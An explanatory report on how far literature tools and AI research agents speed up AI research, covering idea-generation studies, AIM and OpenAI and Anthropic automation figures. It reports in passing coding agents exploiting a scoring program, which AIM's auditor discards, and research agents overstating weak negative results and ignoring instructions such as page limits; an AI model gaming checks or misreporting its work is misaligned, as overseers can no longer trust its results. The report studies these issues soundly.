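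The size of q is hard to estimate in practice. One of Owen's participants spent a month on sparse attention variants from published papers. Literature tools might have saved some of that time, but the participant presumably still needed to learn which variant worked in their own model, and also mentioned that some papers are not reproducible. The SkyPilot team's work on llama.cpp is more encouraging because reading changed which experiments the agent ran, a benefit that Amdahl's law does not account for. But the project had no controlled comparison, and a well-informed engineer might have known the same tricks.

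The best-known case of rediscovery in machine learning is backpropagation, the method for working out how each number in a neural network should change during training. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described its mathematical core in his 1970 thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular among neural-network researchers in 1986, after others had reached it independently. Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors, so someone searching for work on neural networks would not have found his thesis. A tool that searches by meaning might do better with such a case today. But the value of q depends on how often ordinary projects repeat old work, which one famous example does not show.

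### Paper numbers and the burden of knowledge

The more papers there are, the more likely a team is to miss one that matters. NeurIPS accepted fewer than 700 papers in 2017 and, judging by GPTZero's figures, around 5,000 in 2025. Skimming 5,000 papers at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours, or about 21 working weeks.

These counts overstate how much any one researcher has to read. Most papers are irrelevant to a given project, and researchers rely on colleagues and citations to find the relevant ones. Some of the growth is also filler, as the arXiv moderators found with review articles, which slows searching without adding knowledge. A tool that screens out filler mostly restores the speed researchers had when there were fewer papers.

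The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrower specialists need larger teams. Jones found in American patent records that inventors were becoming older at their first patent and more specialised, and were working in larger teams.

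If the same holds for AI research, literature tools could, besides saving time, let a compression specialist use a result from hardware design without first finding a hardware specialist. They could also help newcomers reach the frontier of research sooner. The optimist among Forethought's interviewees had something similar in mind, since a system that has read everything does not have to specialise.

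However, the burden may be lighter in machine learning than in older sciences. New methods often make earlier ones irrelevant, so newcomers can skip much of the older work. Much of what researchers must learn is also practical skill in getting large experiments to work, and papers teach little of that. One of Owen's participants doubted that research gains much from automating implementation, because writing the code themselves and remembering each decision helps researchers understand later failures. Similarly, someone who knows a result only from a summary may be unable to judge when it will fail.

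### The case for other limits

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that reading limits the pace at frontier laboratories, because they already have plenty of ideas. One of Forethought's interviewees said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. Another listed many things a team could try to improve, including architectures, data curation and optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), and said that testing any of them would still take computing power. If a team already has more ideas than it can test, a tool that finds more of them only adds to the backlog.

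Much of what a frontier team needs to know never appears in a paper. One of Owen's participants emphasised that much of their work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would not mention. Another had to reverse-engineer the chips' design to write faster code for them. Companies also hold back some of what they learn, so a literature tool can draw only on what competitors are willing to publish.

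The shortage of computing power is the strongest of these objections, and OpenAI expects that it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. But scarce computing power also makes it more important to choose the right experiments. Suppose a team has 100 candidate experiments, 10 of which would lead to an improvement, but can run only 20. If it chooses at random, it will find 2 improvements on average. If a literature search correctly rules out 40 of the 90 useless experiments, 20 runs chosen at random from the remaining 60 will find 3.3 on average. The team would find two thirds more improvements with the same processors, even if the search saved no reading time.

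This example overstates the tool's benefit. An experienced team does not choose experiments at random and may already know that those 40 are useless, in which case the search adds nothing. Published failures can also mislead, because many of them come from smaller models than a frontier laboratory would use. According to Forethought's interviews, some techniques fail at small scale but work at a larger one. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve a model like GPT-2. If 4 of the 40 experiments that the literature ruled out would have worked at the team's own scale, the remaining 60 contain only 6 good ones, and 20 runs find 2, the same number as choosing at random from all 100.

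For engineers at a frontier laboratory, the hours saved on reading are probably worth a few percent, and the sceptic is right about that part. A larger effect would have to come from choosing better experiments, and it would be greatest for people without a frontier laboratory's records of what has failed. One of Forethought's interviewees suspected that a small number of experiments provide most of the value in AI research. If so, a paper that led a team to one of them could be worth more than all the hours a tool saves, but the team would still have to recognise that the idea was valuable.

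## From existing papers to new research ideas

Developers of idea-generation systems want software to draw new ideas from existing papers and then pick the ones that seem worth testing. So far the software is much better at producing ideas than at picking the good ones, and several experiments in machine learning show how large the difference is.

### The usual steps

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) describe a deliberately simple system they built at Stanford, which shows how most of these tools work. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024, to propose research on prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model. A user gave it a topic, such as prompting methods that make models state fewer falsehoods.

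The model begins by searching Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. It can search by keyword, look up a particular paper or follow a paper's references, and it stops once it has 120 papers. It then scores each paper on its relevance, on whether it reports computational experiments, and on how likely it is to inspire a new project.

Next the model writes 4,000 short ideas. Each request contains six worked examples, the titles of the ideas the model has already written, and the titles and abstracts of ten of the best-scoring papers. Because the requests don't include the full papers, the model often has to build on work without information about its limits.

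Many of the ideas repeat each other, so another program filters them. It turns each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how closely any two lists point in the same direction (1 means identical), and drops every idea that scores above 0.8 against an earlier one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas remained, and the share of new ideas fell with each batch, so a longer run would have added little.

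The model expands the remaining ideas into full proposals and ranks them. Si and his co-authors found that it was bad at scoring proposals but better at choosing between two, so they used a Swiss-system tournament, as in chess. In each of five rounds, the program pairs proposals with similar point totals, and the model gives a point to the better one in each pair. For 200 proposals this takes 500 comparisons, instead of the 19,900 needed to compare every possible pair. If the better proposal always won, about six would finish with five points.

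To check the ranking, the team showed the model pairs of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Each pair had one accepted and one rejected paper, and the model picked the accepted one 71.4 percent of the time. A last step searches for published work that resembles each proposal and discards proposals that match it too closely.

Some systems also run experiments and revise the idea based on the results. Kong and colleagues describe one called ARIS, which ran more than 20 experiments overnight, dropped the claims that the results did not support, and raised its draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5.

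### Experts preferred the machine's ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto then compared their system with people. They recruited 49 language-processing researchers, each of whom wrote one idea within ten days for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. The system supplied an idea on the same topic as each of these. Si also chose the 49 system ideas he liked best, only 17 of which matched the model's own selections.

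A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and in a small test experts could not tell the human ones from the others. Seventy-nine reviewers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from. Some reviewers had also contributed ideas, and 104 people took part in total.

On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the system's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was significant in every statistical test the team ran. The system's ideas also scored higher for excitement, 5.19 to 4.55, but that difference was no longer significant when the team averaged the reviews of each idea. Human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility. The overall scores were almost equal, 4.85 for the system and 4.68 for people, and Si's hand-picked set scored highest, at 5.34.

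The human ideas were not the researchers' best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot, they spent 5.5 hours on average, and they typically ranked the result in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The system's ideas were better than the decent ones a doctoral student could produce in an afternoon, so it is still useful to anyone who needs many candidates.

The reviewers' judgement is a bigger worry. Their overall scores closely followed excitement and novelty but were almost unrelated to feasibility. They agreed on which ideas belonged near the top and which near the bottom only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Reviewers of finished papers at ICLR 2024 reached 71.9 percent on the same measure. The best language-model judge, the same pairwise ranker that had done well on conference papers, agreed with the experts 53.3 percent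 of the time. This undermines the tournament, because its ranking depends on the judge's accuracy.

### Carrying out the ideas removed the lead

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether ideas that sounded good worked in practice. They paid 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each participant chose preferred topics and received a random idea from them without learning whether it came from a person or an AI. Participants had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper. They could adjust the experiments but not the central method. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers and code blind.

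| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the human ideas held steady on every measure except the overall score. The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas. They ended up scoring lower than the human ideas on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their lead.

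The participants made about three changes to each idea in both groups, most often to the datasets, models and prompt details. Six AI proposals included having native speakers or other people judge the results, which was too expensive, so the participants used automatic scoring instead. One of those proposals had received its high excitement score partly because of the native speakers. But leaving out all six did not change the findings.

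Most of the drop seems to come from what reviewers could see after execution. Before execution, they often assumed that the method would work and scored it accordingly. Afterwards, they could see that a method barely beat a simple prompt, cost a lot to run, or lacked a comparison with strong alternatives. People spent longer carrying out the human ideas, 113 hours against 94 for the AI ideas, which may have helped those projects a little, although reviewers rated the code quality of both groups the same.

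Scores given before execution also poorly predicted those given afterwards. Among the AI ideas, the ones reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to excite them less than the others after execution. A team that tests only the proposals its experts like best may therefore gain little from the filtering. Testing the 24 AI ideas also took about 2,250 hours of skilled work, more than a year for one person, and the system could write thousands more ideas in that time.

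These ideas came from a model that is now more than two years old, and all of them concerned prompting, which needs little computing power. A current model would probably propose better projects, but that would not show that people or models could pick out the best ones before testing them.

### Borrowed ideas that a search does not catch

Reviewers can also overrate an idea's novelty because they do not know the paper it repeats. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated documents had copied earlier work and to look for the source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from the Stanford system, four examples its creators had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist.

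The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the suspected sources' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 percent. The figure rises to 36 percent if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source's authors.

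People told to look for copying tend to find it, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. Researchers also reinvent things, but the experts did not examine any human proposals in this way, so the study cannot show whether the machine does so more often.

One of the published examples proposed a way to measure a language model's uncertainty about its answers. It described a "resonance graph" where an earlier paper had used a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each item is connected to each of the others. The rest of the method also matched, and the earlier paper's authors agreed that the two methods were the same. The reviewers in the blind comparison had not noticed the match.

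The system's novelty check had also missed it. A model writes search queries about the proposal until it has made ten attempts or collected 100 papers, then compares the proposal with each of the ten most similar papers. The check rejects only about 1 percent of proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi tested where checks for copied research ideas fail. They had GPT-4o turn 480 published papers into disguised research proposals, then asked two models to detect the copying with different amounts of help.

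| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the paper it copied | 88.8 percent detected | 89.0 percent detected |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3 percent | 68.5 percent |
| The proposal alone | 1.3 percent | 32.7 percent |

The models were good at comparing two documents but much worse at finding the right document to compare. If they compared papers equally well whether they were given the source or had to search for it, Claude's searches found the source about 58 percent of the time and GPT-4o's about 77 percent. GPT-4o had written the disguised versions, which probably gave it an advantage. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

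A search can miss the source for several reasons. The model bases its queries on the proposal, so new terminology leads it to the wrong papers. It compares the proposal with only ten papers, one at a time, so a proposal that takes a third of its method from each of three papers may not look too close to any of them. The model may also be repeating a paper from its training data that the search never returns. A clean result therefore means only that this search found nothing.

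The last two rows also show that models judge very poorly whether something is new when they rely on memory. Removing the literature search lowered Claude's score by 50 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 36.

Borrowing matters less to a team that just wants a better model, because an old method that works is as useful as a new one. But the team would want to know that the method is old, since the original paper reports how well it worked and where it failed.

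### A system that tests its ideas

If neither experts nor models can reliably choose among untested ideas, the obvious remedy is to test more of them. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentic Idea Manager, a system that researchers at Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison built for this purpose. It works on tasks where a program can score the result, such as making an attention calculation run faster, and it has a fixed budget of experiments.

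AIM begins with Claude Code writing a short research brief from the task description, and language models generate a pool of ideas. In each round, a model groups related ideas, then ranks the groups and the untested ideas within them by how promising they look given the results so far. Another model call picks the ideas to test next, choosing each time whether to follow the rankings or try a lower-ranked idea in case the rankings are wrong. Separate coding agents write, run and improve the programs.

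Another model then audits each result and discards scores that a coding agent obtained by exploiting the scoring program. If the code does something other than the idea described, the auditor rewrites the idea to match the code, so that later rounds build on what actually ran. Finally, the system records what it has learned and proposes new ideas by refining a successful one, combining several, repairing a failure, or starting somewhere new.

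Choi and colleagues describe a task in which the system chooses training examples to make a model better at following instructions. By the third round it had 33 ideas in four groups. It ranked one group highest because an idea in it had scored 0.377, the best result so far, and it marked down ideas that used a language model to judge the examples, since these had already failed. The top group had six untested ideas. The one ranked first, which balanced the sources of the examples and filtered out very short answers, scored only 0.119. The one ranked fifth, which sorted examples by their wording, scored 0.377 and tied the best result. The system had ranked these two ideas in the wrong order even with earlier results to learn from, and the error showed only when they were tested.

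AIM averaged 67.0 percent on five tasks about making programs faster, against 65.4 for the next best system. On five longer tasks in model development and graphics-chip programming, it averaged 55.8 against 50.9. The team also tested AIM on the attention task with its main parts removed or replaced one at a time. The full system scored 90.5, compared with 85.9 without the grouping and ranking, 87.6 without the auditor, and 88.1 with a fixed schedule instead of the flexible budget. Each of these scores averages a few runs on a single task, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

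### What papers add when tests are cheap

Other systems search over code instead of ideas. They write a program, score it, change it and keep the better versions. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) test agents of this kind on MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. They varied the kinds of change an agent could make to its program and the strategy for choosing which version to change next. On a smaller version of the benchmark, the best combination raised the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal from 39.6 to 47.7 percent.

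AdaEvolve, one of several code-search systems in Choi and colleagues' comparison, scored 82.7 on the task of choosing training examples, well ahead of AIM's 61.8. The researchers suspect that success on that task depended on patiently tuning one recipe, which suits a program that keeps improving its best version. On the five speed tasks, AdaEvolve averaged 63.3, better than three of the four rival systems that searched over ideas, even though the team had given all four a research brief.

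The same researchers also worked out when it pays to search widely. Suppose there are K different directions, G of them are close to the best, and a system tries n of them at random. The chance that it hits at least one good direction is

1 − (K − G choose n) / (K choose n)

where "K choose n" is the number of ways to pick n things out of K. With 100 directions, of which 5 are good, trying 14 gives a 54 percent chance of success. Now suppose a literature search correctly rules out 50 of the 95 poor directions. The same 14 trials then succeed 82 percent of the time. Without the search, the system would need 29 trials to do as well, so reading has saved 15 trials.

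The value of 15 trials depends on how long each one takes. AIM could run 300 experiments in six hours on the speed tasks. If each direction needs a dozen experiments, 15 directions take less than four hours of unattended computing. At 100 hours of skilled work per idea, as in the Stanford follow-up, they take 1,500 hours. The literature is therefore least valuable where a program can check results quickly, which is also where agents are already strongest. For instance, automated searches have outperformed skilled people at speeding up the training of small language models and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one.

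Direct measurements of how much papers contribute to good ideas are harder to interpret. The tests that removed parts of AIM all kept the research brief, so they measure the benefit of organising ideas, not of prior knowledge. The SkyPilot team gave its agent papers and rival programs at the same time, so that project doesn't isolate the effect of papers either. A clean test would give the same agent the same tasks and budget, with and without access to papers.

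### Open questions from unpublished papers

Much research has no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test agents on such work, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. The other called for an alarm that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

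Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, web access, and GPUs for experiments. One author from each original paper then reviewed the resulting paper as if for the conference. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the program that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

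From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures.

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They rejected promising hypotheses after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then presented weak negative results as findings.
- They responded unimaginatively to criticism. Each agent had a reviewing model that read its drafts round after round and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which recommended accepting early drafts.
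- They did not start again when an approach failed. The agent working on the alarm ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and kept to its negative conclusion for the rest of the run.
- They managed their resources badly, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran over the conference's page limit.

The first three are failures of judgement and the last two are failures to manage a long project, but none is a failure to find earlier work. Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents read the literature and proposed ideas well, but they ran into trouble when their first experiments gave disappointing results.

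Knowledge of earlier work still played a part. The agents' papers cited 16 and 36 sources, while the original papers cited 52 and 69. The reviewer of the alarm paper thought it mostly repeated two earlier studies. But before submission, the agent's own automated reviewer had also criticized the paper for largely confirming what people already believed. The agent submitted it anyway, so a better search tool would not have helped.

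Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The organisers acknowledge that some of them had publicly doubted that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help. To check whether their set-up was to blame, they repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, although this agent spent its whole budget in about two days instead of leaving money unspent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

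The agents also had to work alone. A researcher who had spent months on the question would probably have spotted the weak datasets on the first day and sent the agent back to look for better ones. With that guidance, the agent might have saved the researcher weeks of engineering.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of frontier AI development consists of working on open questions like these two and how much consists of raising scores that a program can check. Agents already do well at raising such scores, and papers seem to help them least with that work.

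## How AI researchers use the tools, inside and outside the laboratories

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their research their own AI agents do. These figures draw on the records of whole research departments, while the interview studies covered 38 people in total. But each company chose what to measure, and both have reasons to make their models look useful. The evidence from universities and smaller firms is thinner and consists mainly of ChatGPT usage figures, a survey and a census of public code.

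### Agent hours at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher used inference (the computing a trained model does to produce its answers) worth more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

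eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of running time, summed over the agents that people start and the helpers those agents start. Four agents running in parallel for a little over six hours would reach that total. Running time is a poor guide to output, so the figure does not mean that research at OpenAI goes three or four times as fast. An agent that watches a training run overnight may add ten hours where a person would have checked twice, and an agent that repeats a badly designed experiment also adds hours.

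These working conditions are unusual. The median OpenAI researcher spends as much on model use in five working days as Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents for a six-day research project, which was $3,000.

The number of experiments per person running them also rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a great deal over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. The average experiment may also be worth less now that people can start one with a short instruction.

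OpenAI's researchers seem to have had plenty of experiments waiting in August. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, because early tests suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, so total use fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers had found other uses for the processors within days, which fits the complaint in Forethought's interviews that experiments were already queuing. Some of the replacement experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they displaced.

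On this basis, OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern", a goal it set in 2025. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't match the growth in these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

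### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by the six phases of research in Epoch AI's task list. Every category grew between January and August. Code, which already dominated in January, increased notably, as did technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning stayed minimal.

Output token counts are a poor measure of how much agents read. An agent that reads forty papers takes in perhaps half a million tokens and may then write a single paragraph about them. If OpenAI counts only what the agents write, that work adds one paragraph to the total, while a long but routine program adds thousands of tokens. Output tokens also measure planning poorly, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and can matter more than a month of code. OpenAI's written account gives no separate figure for the study of outside work.

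The agents need substantial help with longer tasks. OpenAI had another agent judge whether its researchers' sessions succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would take. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over the last six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70 percent of such tasks, they would complete fewer than 35 percent without help. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the true success rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

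Anthropic reports better results, but the two sets of figures are hard to compare. Its most open-ended sessions reached a success rate of 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and a session counts as successful only if it needed no corrections. Anthropic grouped its sessions by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI grouped its tasks by length, and an open-ended problem such as a crashed training job can take an agent only ten minutes. Both companies used their own models to judge their own agents' work.

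### The quiet help channel

At OpenAI, researchers can ask for technical help in an internal channel, which has received fewer new posts as the use of agents has grown. OpenAI is not aware of these questions moving to another human-run channel. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Colleagues say that coding agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure.

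This may be the closest either company's account comes to evidence about research synthesis, although OpenAI doesn't describe it that way. The answer to why a training job crashes when it moves to a new cluster is probably scattered across code, error logs and old discussions. An agent with access to that material can search and synthesize the company's private records as a deep-research agent does with public papers. The records also contain much of what papers leave out, such as failed settings and the reasons a team abandoned them. If agents are answering questions from these records, they are removing one of the delays that Owen's interviewees complained about most.

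The falling traffic at OpenAI has other possible explanations. The infrastructure may have become more reliable, or researchers may be asking colleagues in private messages. Agents might also be solving problems by trying one setting after another, without consulting any records. In a case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and some text about the incident. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crash, finishing in two hours what would normally take two or three days. Reading played only a small part in that work, and traffic at OpenAI would fall whether its agents solved problems by reading or by experimenting.

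Researchers who no longer ask each other for help may also hear less about what other teams are doing. One Anthropic employee described the small favours that colleagues used to do for each other as a gift economy, in which each request created some mutual awareness. Agents would have to make up for the loss of that awareness too.

### Four measures of speed at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures range from under 2 to 52 because they measure different things. Three come from its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last comes from its August 2026 risk report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

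| Date | What Anthropic measured | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Staff estimates of their output, compared with having no AI | about 4 times |
| April 2026 | Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it | about 52 times |
| April to June 2026 | Lines of code a typical engineer merged per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| August 2026 | Pace of internal AI research, compared with having no AI | significantly faster, but less than 2 times |

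Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

The estimate of 4 is the median answer from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. It suspects that many respondents did not think hard about the question, and it cites research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, which found that programmers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

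A participant in a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, pointed out that output is also hard to estimate. When agents speed up coding, people produce much more code than they would if they were simply faster at everything. Take a researcher who spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 on analysis. If agents make coding ten times faster, the researcher can write four times as much code in 8 hours and spend the other 32 on analysis, producing 1.6 times as much analysis as before. A researcher asked for a single estimate of the increase in output could honestly say 4 times, 1.6 times or anything in between.

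Even if the poll's figure of 4 is accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic's research advances four times as fast, because experiments still take time to run. Amdahl's law gives a rough way to reconcile the poll with the risk report. If labour becomes 4 times as fast and the whole project goes less than twice as fast, then work limited by labour took up less than two thirds of the project's original time. The rest would be waiting for experiments and other things that agents don't speed up. This calculation treats the poll as exact and ignores the five months and the newer models between the two estimates, so it shows only that the figures need not contradict each other.

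Human review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, where staff now produce code faster than people can review it. An automated Claude reviewer reads every change first. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Staff have also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

Globaia, an educational website, reports a newer estimate from METR. According to its summary, METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, examining internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. Globaia reports that METR found roughly twice the pace of progress, and links this result to well-specified tasks. That would be close to Anthropic's own judgement in August. Because the figure is second-hand, it deserves less confidence than the companies' own documents until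 METR's account confirms it.

### The training-code speed test

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

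Each model starts from the same code, so the exercise is useful for comparing models. The size of the speed-up is less informative, because a good engineer or model could make a wasteful program many times faster, and the code a laboratory already uses for its largest models has far less waste left to remove. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speed-up as a gain in real training. The company also treats the exercise as a miniature research loop, but the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance.

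### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement, which is harder. It collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude had investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took the work off course for a while. Several Claude models were given only the work before that point and proposed the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

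There were 129 such moments. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51 percent of them, and Mythos Preview did so in 64 percent in April 2026. With a sample this small, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose the 129 moments for the researcher's mistakes, so they are not a fair sample of research decisions. A model could do better than the researcher at every one of them without making better decisions overall. Researchers make many good decisions for each bad one, and they don't know at the time which kind they are making. Anthropic acknowledges that the test does not compare people and models on equal terms. It chose these moments because they are hard and realistic, and they are still useful for comparing models with each other.

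The result depends heavily on which moments are selected. To check whether the judge simply preferred Claude's suggestions, Anthropic repeated the comparison on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

The two results together give a rough idea of how a model would do on ordinary decisions. Let d be the share of moments when the researcher is about to take a detour. If the model wins 64 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest, its overall rate is

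0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

If 10 percent of decisions are detours, the model wins about 24 percent overall. It would reach 50 percent only if about 68 percent of decisions were detours. These percentages are only illustrative, because real sessions also contain many middling moments that neither sample covers.

A model's suggestions can be useful even if they beat the researcher's own choice of next step well under 50 percent of the time. A researcher who looked at the suggestion before each step and could tell when it was better would avoid some detours and lose little the rest of the time. But experts in the Stanford experiments were poor at a similar task, judging untested ideas. The suggestions here also came in the middle of an investigation that a person had already chosen, and Anthropic still sees large gaps when Claude has to choose goals itself.

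### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published the first version of an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses the 0-to-5 scale from Epoch AI's task list. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where AI does most of the task under human supervision. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August. In February it had led less than 1 percent.

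Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90 percent of the work had reached at least level 3, where AI still works under close direction, and none had reached full autonomy at level 5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It said in its own post that it used its models to make the ratings, so Claude in effect rated its own contribution.

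The rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is large, but a scale with whole-number steps can exaggerate a gradual change. If Claude did most of a task under close direction in February and needed slightly less direction in August, the task moved from 3 to 4 on the scale and the index rose, even if the researcher saved only a few minutes.

The index also does not measure speed. If the 26 percent were a share of working time and now took no human time, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law. If the next 64 percent, at level 3, also went 1.5 times as fast and the last tenth did not change, the speed-up would be 1.9. The 1.5 is an assumption, and the calculation is optimistic because supervising agents takes time. Even so, the result is below 2, in line with Anthropic's judgement in August.

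OpenAI and Anthropic both used Epoch AI's list, but their results cannot be compared because OpenAI counted tokens in each phase of research, while Anthropic rated how far Claude had taken over the work. If both published the same measure, outsiders could at least see whether one company's agents were doing more.

Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. It also reported that in one week of July, about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety. For work that AI drove, the share was about 12 percent. One week is a short sample, and computing power does not measure how much safety or other research gained.

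### METR's objections to the survey evidence

Anthropic had relied on a much smaller survey, of 16 employees, for a more consequential judgement in its February 2026 risk report. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research because the model could not take over the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of the company's automated tests were no longer informative because its models already scored near the top, so the argument rested mainly on the survey.

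METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the section's argument. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who put the chance at 1 percent and those who put it at 45 percent would both have chosen it, so even if every respondent did, the risk could still be substantial.

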